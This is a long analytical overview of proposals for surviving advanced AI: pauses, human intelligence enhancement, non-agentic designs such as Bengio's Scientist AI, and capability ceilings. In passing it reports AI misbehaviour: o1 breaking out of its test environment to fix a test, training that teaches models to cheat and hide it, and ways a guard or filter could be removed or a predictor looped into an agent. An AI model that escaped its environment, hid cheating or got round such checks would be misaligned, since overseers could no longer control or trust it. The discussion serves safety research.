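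Christiano would pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until both security and alignment are ready for developers to go further. He thinks continuing at full speed carries a 50% chance of disaster. Security is easier to check than alignment, because a company can hire experts to try to steal its models, but nobody can run a similar test of whether alignment will hold in a system that does not exist yet.

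Resuming in steps makes the decision easier, because judges would only have to decide whether one slightly more capable model is safe, rather than whether superintelligence is, and they would have evidence from the model before it. The hardwired-pause group also suggests scientific preserves under international control, where training-capable chips could remain. Researchers might be able to test a step there before governments allowed it everywhere. The researchers would need to be able to contain the model if its alignment failed.

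## Raising human intelligence before building superhuman AI

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a long halt to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment, because they doubt that today's researchers could. Soares has argued that regulators could judge work on raising intelligence more easily than alignment research, because its risks are lower and its success is easier to recognise. But somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the alignment method these people produced.

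### The proposal

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares blame the difficulty of alignment partly on human overconfidence. They argue that alignment researchers who believe they have a solution are usually wrong, like the alchemists who felt sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose a bad theory, but alignment may allow only one attempt.

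Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before engineers could see its effects on satellite clocks. Yudkowsky and Soares also trust enhanced humans more than AIs that do research. They call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have much the same social feelings as everyone else.

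The proposal is weakest in assuming that more intelligence cures overconfidence. Isaac Newton was one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that even Newton was not intelligent enough, but no one has observed a person as intelligent as they have in mind, so their hope is a guess. Some critics also doubt that a person with an IQ of 200 could control a far more intelligent machine. Supporters reply that the aim is to design a machine that has the right goals and does not need controlling.

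The plan depends on halting AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers might need decades and could not win a race against companies that are six years from superintelligence. They consider enhancement the most promising of several options but are unsure it would work, and they invite people who dislike it to support a halt anyway. Yudkowsky would exempt AI trained only for biology from his moratorium, since it could speed up enhancement research.

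In his 2022 review of alignment plans, Soares covered the idea in two sentences. He wrote, "I doubt we have the time, but sure, go for superbabies," and added that it was as dignified as other ways of walking around the problem. He then thought global coordination could not be done, so he had no reason to expect the extra time that enhancement would need.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to enhancement, has a more exact target. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he proposes creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 205, since IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points. About one person in a trillion would reach it by chance. He uses IQ because researchers can measure it, and accepts that it misses much of what makes a good thinker.

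| Route | Main obstacle | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | Small gains | About 20 years after birth; companies already sell the service |
| Editing or repeated selection before conception | Laboratory-made cells may not develop into a healthy child | About 20 years after the first births |
| Gene editing in adults | Reaching billions of brain cells | Perhaps within a few years of treatment, but research may take decades |
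| Brain interfaces | Too few connections, and electrodes kill neurons | Perhaps within a few years of surgery, but research may take decades |
| Whole-brain emulation | Nobody understands the brain's slower processes well enough | As soon as it works, which is probably far off |

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors choose which to transfer to the womb. A company can read the DNA of each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

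The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

gain in IQ points = *i* × √*R*² × 15 ÷ √2

- *i* is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is about 1.54.
- *R*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. Its square root is the correlation between score and IQ.
- 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points.
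- Dividing by √2 allows for the fact that siblings have only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people.

Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, raises expected IQ by 1.54 × 0.316 × 15 ÷ 1.41, or about 5 points. This assumes that all ten embryos are healthy and that the chosen one leads to a birth.

The formula also assumes that a score works equally well between siblings and between strangers, which is often untrue. Scores partly pick up ancestry and home environment, which siblings share. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, this mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits. *Studying the relationship between intelligence quotient and schizophrenia polygenic scores*, a study of families affected by psychosis, found that a polygenic score for IQ predicted a person's IQ with a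 coefficient of 0.13. The coefficient fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when the score was used to predict how far that person differed from the rest of the family.

The highest published accuracy in predicting cognitive ability from DNA comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. Its preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, which had not been peer reviewed, reported a score that explained 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health database. A later paper, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, published in a journal in April 2026, used 4,642 pairs of British siblings and 736 American pairs and found that the score kept about 88% of its strength within families.

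The journal paper also corrects for the short, unreliable tests that the siblings took, which make any score look less predictive than it is. After correction, the within-family correlation with general ability is about 0.45. Using 0.45 for √*R*² gives a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos, consistent with the six to nine points that Herasight claims, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

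Outsiders cannot fully check the score because the company keeps its weights secret, but the paper reaches the same conclusions with a score built from public data. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, an academic study, does not use Herasight's score. Its score explained 12% of the variance in general ability at age 25, which would give 5 to 6 points before any loss of accuracy within families. A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the maximum gain from ten embryos at about 6 points and the accuracy of existing scores at only 4.9%.

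| Embryos | *i* | Gain if the score explains 5% | Gain if it explains 10% | Gain at Herasight's 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 |

With ten embryos to choose from, the critic's and the company's estimates differ by only an IQ point or two. Even the company's estimate is a gain of about half a standard deviation, far below the seven that Benson-Tilsen wants, and each additional embryo adds less than the one before.

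A small rise in average IQ produces a proportionally larger rise in the number of exceptionally clever people. If every child in a generation gained 5 points, the share with an IQ above 160 would roughly quadruple, from about 32 to 123 in a million. If only 1% of children gained 5 points, the number would rise by about 3%. Embryo selection could therefore produce somewhat more people like today's best researchers if many parents used it, but not a new kind of researcher.

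### Editing and repeated selection

Benson-Tilsen puts most of his hope in stronger changes to eggs, sperm or the cells that give rise to them. Every cell of the child would carry these changes, and the child could pass them on. He describes three methods:

- **Editing.** Scientists use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at chosen places, to insert many favourable variants into stem cells.
- **Iterated meiotic selection.** Scientists grow cells that divide the way egg and sperm precursors do, keep those with the best scores, combine them and repeat. This would fit several generations of selection into a few months in a dish, at a cost he guesses at about $100,000.
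- **Chromosome selection.** Scientists pick the best chromosomes from different cells and put them together in one.

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten ordinary embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen calculates that iterated selection could raise it by more than ten. If the score's correlation with IQ is one third, slightly lower than for the scores he cites, the gain would be 10 × 1/3 × 15, or about 50 IQ points.

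That is less than half of his target. The rest would have to come from better scores, stronger selection or unusually intelligent parents. The calculation also assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has. Researchers have tested the scores only on people within the natural range, so a gain of 50 points is an extrapolation.

The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably give laboratory-made eggs and sperm the right epigenetic marks, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. An embryo needs the right pattern of these marks to develop normally. Scientists can test possible solutions in animals, so progress is faster than for methods they can only judge by measuring human intelligence. Some enthusiasts expect a working method within five to ten years, in which case the first children would reach adulthood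 in the 2050s.

### Changing adult brains

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. One approach is to edit genes associated with intelligence in adults' brain cells. An embryo starts as a single cell, but a treatment for an adult would have to reach billions of cells, as one contributor to *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* noted in 2023. It would also have to cross the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Editing tools can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

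Another approach uses electrodes implanted in the brain. Connecting a brain to a computer helps little if nobody knows what the computer should calculate, so Benson-Tilsen prefers to connect brain areas to each other, or to connect two people, and let the neurons learn to use the link. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain, against about a tenth in rodents, so extra wiring might make people smarter. In 2024 he estimated that implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect would probably need more than a million. Linking two people might need a hundred times fewer connections, though he is unsure how much it would improve their thinking. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

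Nobody has shown that either approach makes a healthy adult much cleverer, so both would need many experiments, each of which could take months or years to produce one data point. Animal experiments would help little, because no test of animal intelligence carries over well to humans. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen concludes that adult methods would probably take decades unless a government funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

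Actual funding is much smaller. The philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to spend $2–4 million in 2026 on human enhancement and empowerment. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen, who advised on the grants, asked for ways to get gene editors into the brain and for evidence that large gains are possible in adults.

### Whole-brain emulation

To emulate a brain, scientists would scan it in detail and simulate it on a computer. The simulated person could think faster than a biological one, and many copies could work at once. MIRI's 2024 strategy update gave brain emulation as an example of the enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

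Benson-Tilsen is much more sceptical. Scientists know a fair amount about what happens in a neuron within a second but very little about changes that take longer than about five seconds, and he thinks learning and creative thought depend on these slower changes. Researchers would probably fill the gaps by adjusting the simulation until it worked, which could produce a human-like mind with distorted values. Since programmers could copy and modify the result, even a partial success might help somebody build dangerous AI, which would defeat the purpose of enhancing humans first.

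Forecasts of brain emulation differ widely. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's overview, a commenter cited a prediction market that put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48%. Another commenter replied that such markets are a poor guide to distant events because traders prefer bets that pay out soon. Scientists finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024, and a wiring map alone does not show how the connections change as the animal learns.

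### Too slow without a long halt

A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that a child conceived today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds superhuman AI, the chance of reaching year 25 without it is about 28%. At 10% a year, it is about 7%. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview had researched enhancement for several years, then switched to alignment because there was not enough time for even one generation.

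Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancing children would be almost useless if superhuman AI arrived within 15 years. One of his two replies is that superhuman AI might take longer, since current models have acquired most of their abilities by copying human work. This is harder to believe after the jumps in mathematics and cybersecurity that Pachocki reported.

His other reply is about the value of speed. Suppose enhancement would remove the danger in 50 years, and faster research could cut this to 40. The benefit is the chance that superhuman AI would first have arrived in those ten years. If the chance of arrival is 5% a year, the benefit is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, it is about 1 point. Both are large when human survival is at stake, but they assume that enhanced people would succeed, and Benson-Tilsen says their chances might not be high.

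Both replies matter less if there is a halt. MIRI's proposed treaty could last long enough for children conceived during it to grow up, but the ten-year hardwired pause would end when a child conceived on its first day was nine. Benson-Tilsen points out that bringing the solution forward by a year is worth as much as extending a pause by a year, so he would start the research now.

### Medical risk and consent

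Embryo selection adds no new genetic variants, so its direct medical risk is low, but its benefits are uncertain. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic scores alone, because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health. That study examined breast cancer scores, but its concern applies at least as much to scores for intelligence.

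Editing is riskier. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and an epigenetic error could harm a child for life. A variant that raises intelligence might also cause disease. Herasight's researchers found no sign of this in their data, where siblings with higher scores had less heart and metabolic disease. This is reassuring about differences as large as those between siblings, but not about a change ten times as large. Chicken breeders have made birds about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, and many of these birds have serious health problems. Defenders of enhancement reply that breeders chose growth over health and that parents would choose differently.

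Children cannot volunteer for a risky experiment as adults can. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this and suggests that the same methods could make children unusually healthy and sane. He also argues against going beyond seven standard deviations because that would add unnecessary risk. But scientists would be testing the methods' safety on the first children, and would need many years to learn the results.

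### Unequal access and eugenics

Rich parents would probably be the first to use any of these methods. The scores also work less well for some groups. Herasight's score, for example, keeps only about 66% of its effect in African Americans, so a 7-point gain would shrink to about 5 points. Companies could reduce this gap by collecting better data, but cheaper IVF alone would not.

Eugenics is a fair concern. In the twentieth century, governments in the United States, Germany and elsewhere sterilised people they considered unfit, often on the basis of supposed low intelligence. Supporters of enhancement answer that parents would decide freely and that the state would not forbid anyone to have children. This removes the worst feature of the old programmes, but parents could still face pressure from employers, schools and other parents, and people with low scores could face discrimination. *Precautions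 for polygenic embryo selection* describes similar criticism of earlier embryo tests. Critics argued that choosing embryos by sex could reinforce discrimination against women, and that genetic testing encourages people to think genes explain everything about a person.

Another problem with the alignment plan is that it would create children for a purpose. A person designed to save the world might prefer to be a musician, and it would be wrong to force them to do otherwise. Benson-Tilsen responds that if enough parents choose enhancement for their own reasons, some of the children will probably become interested in alignment by themselves. He also argues that enhancement projects must involve the public and regulators from the start, and that ignoring them would betray society.

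### Cleverer people could speed up AI

Many very clever people already work on making AI more capable, and people whose intelligence had been raised might do the same. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects the arguments against his own position. The most worrying is that cleverer people would greatly speed up the invention of new AI methods, which depends mainly on difficult ideas, but would speed up regulation less, because it depends more on explaining, negotiating and giving politicians time to think. AI developers could then outrun the people trying to control them.

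This would be a particular problem for MIRI's plan because a generation of geniuses would include more people able to find AI methods that need little compute. Raising human intelligence, the project the halt is meant to protect, could therefore make the halt harder to maintain.

Benson-Tilsen makes the opposite case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). One of his arguments is a reversal test. If making everyone less intelligent would not lower the risk, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then raising it would probably lower the risk. He admits that this is not proof, since a change could be good in the long run but bad during the few decades when superhuman AI is within reach.

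His better argument is that extra intelligence should help alignment more than capabilities. Developers can build a dangerous AI by trial and error because they survive the failed attempts, but building a safe one may require getting it right the first time, which depends much more on understanding. He also expects smarter people to see the danger sooner, and their warnings to make it harder for AI developers to dismiss critics as ignorant. But he concedes that smart people can deceive themselves, and money and status would still draw many of them to AI companies.

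### The values of enhanced people

Some critics find it inconsistent to fear machines because nobody can fully understand them, yet trust people with an IQ of 300, who would also be hard to understand and would still want status and power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced humans would keep ordinary brains and emotions. They admit that a power grab is a reasonable fear, but think institutions could manage the risk if the people were visibly altruistic to begin with, became more intelligent slowly and had the right incentives.

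These safeguards suit adults better than embryos. An institution can choose kind adults and enhance them step by step, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will become a kind person. The safeguards are therefore hardest to apply to embryo enhancement, the route Benson-Tilsen considers most likely to work. Governments could wait until the children grew up and then choose whom to trust with alignment research, but that would not restrict what the others did with their abilities. Benson-Tilsen opposes limiting enhancement to people judged to be good, because he thinks such limits would be unworkable and would justifiably cause conflict.

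## Building systems that do not act as agents

Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers so that someone can give a very capable machine the right goals. Another response is to build very capable machines that have no goals of their own, or no power to pursue them. Alignment could still fail in such machines, but the failure would probably do much less harm.

### What makes a system an agent

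Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn and reason, which includes planning over many steps.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has one because it plays to win.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person who is fully paralysed may be very intelligent but has almost none.

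An agent also needs memory to keep track of its goal and what it has already tried. Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI needs all three parts to escape human control, so removing any one of them should prevent most disasters of this kind.

The same model can work with or without agency. Suppose a shop owner wants to reduce unsold stock.

| Part of agency | The model answers a question | The model acts as an agent |
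|---|---|---|
| Goal | Describe ways to reduce the stock | Reduce the stock |
| Memory | The question and the sales data | A record of each step and its result |
| Planning | One list of suggestions | New steps until the stock falls |
| Power to act | Text on the owner's screen | Control of prices, orders and email |

A developer can make a model act as an agent without changing the model. This only requires a scaffold, a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result.

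Suppose the model's output is that the fastest way to reduce the stock is to cancel all supplier orders. If the model only answers questions, the owner can read the suggestion and ignore it, but if it acts as an agent, it may cancel the orders before the owner notices.

Removing agency also weakens a central step in Soares's argument for the sharp left turn, the claim that a competent system will stop accepting shutdown even if it was trained to accept it. A system without goals gains nothing by staying on. It might still give wrong answers, but it would have no reason to coordinate them toward a goal, and people would decide whether to act on each one.

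### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and tricking anyone would serve no purpose. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice.

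Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the two steps, he expected general AI to arrive as a tool. He thought it might help so much with AI safety that earlier theories about building friendly AI would become unnecessary.

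The weakness is in the first step. *Tools versus agents* describes asking a tool to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to cure all diseases and the other to kill everyone. Any reader would reject the second plan, but a reader could approve a subtler harmful one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might leave out a plan's main drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible. Branwen adds that people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

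Tool AI cannot carry out plans, but it still runs a powerful search for them. Its safety therefore depends on how well the reader understands the plans, which become harder to understand as the system becomes more capable.

### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the assumption that very capable AI has to be a single general mind. He expects a large collection of services, each performing a task, including one that develops new services. Together they could do anything a general AI could do, because people could order a new service whenever a new task came up.

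Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator would need broad knowledge of the world to choose the right words, but its task would still be limited. He argues that engineering design also breaks down into subtasks that need no agent. Different services could check each other's work, and he thinks collusion between them would be easy to disrupt.

Some researchers expect an agent that rewrites its own code to drive rapid progress in AI. Drexler replies that AI research, like other work, is a set of tasks, so specialised services could automate it without any such agent. His proposal is therefore a poor way to gain time, because it would permit recursive self-improvement as long as many separate systems did the work.

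Drexler himself warns that AI services could help malicious people, be addictive, or make it easier to build a dangerous agent. He also wants more research into what conditions would keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. In a later remark quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says he takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important.

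Companies have since moved away from specialised services. A single frontier model now translates, plans and writes code, and its developer often sells it as an agent. Developers could still confine such a model to limited tasks, but they would have to choose to do so.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues' Scientist AI is the most detailed of the three designs and the only one intended to remove goals through training. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

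The world model weighs each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data if the theory is true × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer theory gets about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight (2⁻¹⁰). The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives a new drug a 90% chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it no chance. The machine should put the chance of serious harm at 45%. An ordinary model might use only the second theory and classify the drug as safe.

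The system learns largely from human writing, which contains lies and ambitions as well as facts. Bengio and his colleagues do not want it to imitate the lies and ambitions, so the training data separate a claim from the fact that somebody made it. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company has declared its product safe, the data record that the company made the statement. The system then judges from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

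Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, a property its designers call consequence invariance. Developers are also not allowed to choose between two versions by checking which one's predictions came true after release, because this could favour a version that influenced events to match its predictions. The system answers each question with no memory of earlier ones.

Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. More compute should bring the system closer to that probability, so in theory its honesty improves along with its capabilities. If this works, Scientist AI is a technical agenda that addresses capabilities outrunning alignment, and the hard-alignment hypothesis is wrong about at least one kind of AI.

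### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design. It had about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

Its main publication so far is a safety argument from July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define a dangerous predictor as one whose chance of causing serious harm exceeds a chosen threshold, even with a safety filter on its answers. They then set a limit on the chance that training produces one:

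chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with about the same training error. They expect it to be tiny, because causing serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions.
- *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. They expect it to be small, because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

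If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million, but these numbers are only an illustration. The researchers argue that both factors are small but do not measure them in a real system. They propose experiments to test their assumptions.

The argument leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also does not show that the training data contain enough information to recognise every important danger. The paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for doing so.

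LawZero has also published a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models. Its researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could notice that it is being trained. If it could, developers would have more reason to doubt a model's good behaviour during training.

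In November, Bengio said LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals because dangerous AI now seemed closer than he had expected. In CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he explains that current training almost systematically teaches AI to cheat and to hide its cheating, and that LawZero aims to demonstrate a method that does not. The 2025 plan already included the quicker option of adapting an existing frontier model as a safety filter. That would be easier than training a Scientist AI from scratch, but the adapted model could keep the human-like tendencies the full design is meant to avoid.

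### Putting a predictor in a loop

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting the result back to it. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge this and propose that a second copy of the system check each question and answer.

The 2026 version of this filter compares the odds of harm with and without the system's answer. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it, the odds rise about tenfold. The system withholds its answer if the increase exceeds a set limit.

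The filter works only as long as the person running the system leaves it in place. Someone who stole the model could remove the filter, and so could a company that wanted a more useful product, so Bengio and his colleagues also call for laws and international treaties. These would be hard to enforce because an agent and a question-answering system can use the same model on the same chips. Inspectors who could count chips and stop large training runs would still have to find out what program surrounded the model.

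The system's own advice might even be to run it in a loop. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider all the resources its owner controls, including the tool itself, which is one of the most powerful. The best plan may be to let it act. A person would still have to agree, but the suggestion might be correct and profitable.

### Goals that nobody asked for

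Training might produce a system with goals even if its designers wanted only predictions. Branwen took this worry more seriously after GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, convincingly played the part of agents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

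Neither example rules out Scientist AI, because Scientist AI is trained differently. GPT-3 learned to imitate people, and o1's training also rewarded it for solving problems. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that goal-directed predictors are such a tiny fraction of possible predictors that training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

This reverses a familiar pessimistic argument, made by Soares, that training is unlikely to produce the right goals because so many others are compatible with it. Bengio thinks a dangerous predictor is unlikely because so many harmless ones fit the data equally well. The main disagreement is whether training can find harmless and dangerous predictors equally easily. If the best way to predict a complicated world is to run an internal planner, training could favour planners because they are accurate, and *C*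 could be large.

Bengio and his colleagues reply that a hidden planner would still have to give consistently wrong answers about danger, which would raise its training error. This is convincing for questions that resemble the training data, but weaker for rare catastrophes, where a predictor could be badly wrong without much effect on its average error.

They also require the system to explain its reasoning as a series of statements in ordinary language and to estimate how likely each is to be true. An argument that did not support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, and training would penalise it. But they concede that the system could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

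### Steering the reader

A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who read its answers. If its goal were long-term accuracy, it could do better by giving answers that make people more predictable.

Even an honest system without goals can have this problem. Suppose it predicts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 90% chance of failure, customers may withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. If it publishes 2%, they may keep their money in the bank and it will probably survive. Either prediction could be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which to give.

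In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. That question has one answer, but the answer may be less useful to someone deciding what to announce. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates the effect of publishing each possible answer, and separate code chooses among them using rules that people can inspect. Somebody still has to write good rules.

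Drexler similarly argues that developers can train an advisory system to find the option that would work best if the client chose it, without training it to get the client to choose it. He warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are more appealing than they should be. Consequence-invariant training does not stop a company from selling such a system.

### Whether tools lose to agents

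Branwen's first argument against tool AI is economic. If a person must approve each step, the person eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If human decisions take up half of a trading system's time, for example, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed. In chess matches between teams of people and computers, the humans chose most of the moves at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

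He gives more weight to a second argument, that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose its data, run experiments and decide how long to think will learn more efficiently than one that cannot. And an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so in principle it can do anything a tool can do.

The second argument looked stronger in 2016 than it does now. Language models have learned a wide range of abilities by predicting existing text, without taking actions. But developers have since added training that rewards successful actions, with large gains. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December.

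The commercial incentive to build agents is clearest inside the AI companies. METR estimates that help from AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A company that allowed its models only to answer questions would give up much of that speed while its competitors kept it.

Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions, rather than routine work, to AI. Branwen's example of military drones suggests otherwise. The US Air Force struggled to find enough human pilots, and he saw signs that pressure to keep up was turning human control into a formality.

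Bengio and his colleagues accept that competition favours agents and think only global coordination can change this. They hope governments would be more willing to coordinate if there were a safe way to get many of AI's benefits. Systems that don't act as agents could plausibly provide those benefits in medicine and basic science, where people often just need an answer. This is less plausible in customer service or programming, where customers want the AI to finish the work.

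### Research assistants and guards

A Scientist AI used as a research assistant would propose hypotheses and calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most, and scientists would run the experiments. During a pause, it could do the same for alignment research. People would not have to rely on its motives, as they would with automated researchers that are agents. They would still have to decide whether its arguments were correct, and its speed would matter less if experiments took most of the time.

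Its designers also see a risk in having the system look for the most informative experiment, because it might plan to tamper with the source of the information. They would exclude such plans from the questions it can consider.

A Scientist AI used as a guard would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Companies could keep their agents, and the guard would delay them much less than a person would, so this is the easiest version to persuade companies to adopt. But it gives up the main advantage of non-agentic AI, because the agent could still become misaligned, and safety would then depend on the guard's estimates.

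If agents take a million actions a day and the guard allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the allowed actions could still cause up to 100 harmful events a day. For catastrophic harm the limit would have to be far lower, and nobody could check such small probabilities by counting past accidents.

Bengio thinks the guard must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches. LawZero is too small to train such a system, so it aims to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-scale version. They would have to protect the finished guard as carefully as any frontier model, because anyone who stole it could turn it into an agent by running it in a loop.

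## Setting a ceiling on how general and capable AI may become

Bengio's guard has to be at least as intelligent as the agents it watches, so companies that relied on guards could keep making both the guards and the agents more capable. A ceiling would stop them at a chosen level, whether their systems act as agents or only answer questions. They could still improve AI below that level, which MIRI's halt would forbid. But somebody would have to measure how capable a system is and choose a level at which alignment has not yet broken down.

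Some researchers may already be relying on an informal ceiling. *My Alignment “Plan”* describes a hope that people will refuse to build any AI capable of a sharp left turn. Its author puts the chance of a sharp left turn coming soon enough to matter anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the day, and thinks every current agenda would fail if one came. The author does not consider this hope a good plan, but has no better one.

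### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the fullest proposal for a ceiling. It would forbid systems that combine three properties at or above the level of the best humans: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at mental work). A Go program that beats every human player but is useless for anything else lacks generality, and a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject while a person directs each step lacks autonomy. Aguirre thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that AI systems with the same combination would let companies replace them entirely.

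Bengio would build AI without agency, while Aguirre would let developers choose which of the three properties to limit. Aguirre also thinks a ceiling would be necessary even if the hard-alignment hypothesis proved false and researchers solved alignment, because a few companies could still gain enormous power, and governments might go to war to stop a rival from getting such a system first.

Governments cannot easily measure the three properties, so Aguirre would limit compute. One cap would apply to training, to keep systems from becoming too powerful. Another would apply to running them, to keep them from working too fast, since a system with roughly human abilities could still outrun people if it worked hundreds of times faster. He would write both caps into law and build them into AI chips, using security features like those in modern phones. Developers of systems that combine all three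 properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from strict liability.

A technical appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes a compute total that includes every calculation that could have changed the model's output, including the preparation of its training data. If another AI model wrote some of that data, the compute behind that model counts too. The count goes back to the point where a human made a significant change. A company would have a strong incentive to interpret "significant" broadly, because that would lower its total.

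Aguirre wants to keep general capability at about human level, with the option to go further after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. That was a clearer target in March 2025 than it is now. OpenAI's models have since answered mathematical questions that professional mathematicians had thought about for years, so a ceiling at human level might already require companies to withdraw some abilities.

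### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also proposed a ceiling in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Like Aguirre, they do not base their case on misalignment alone. They argue that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, so raising human intelligence would also raise the ceiling.

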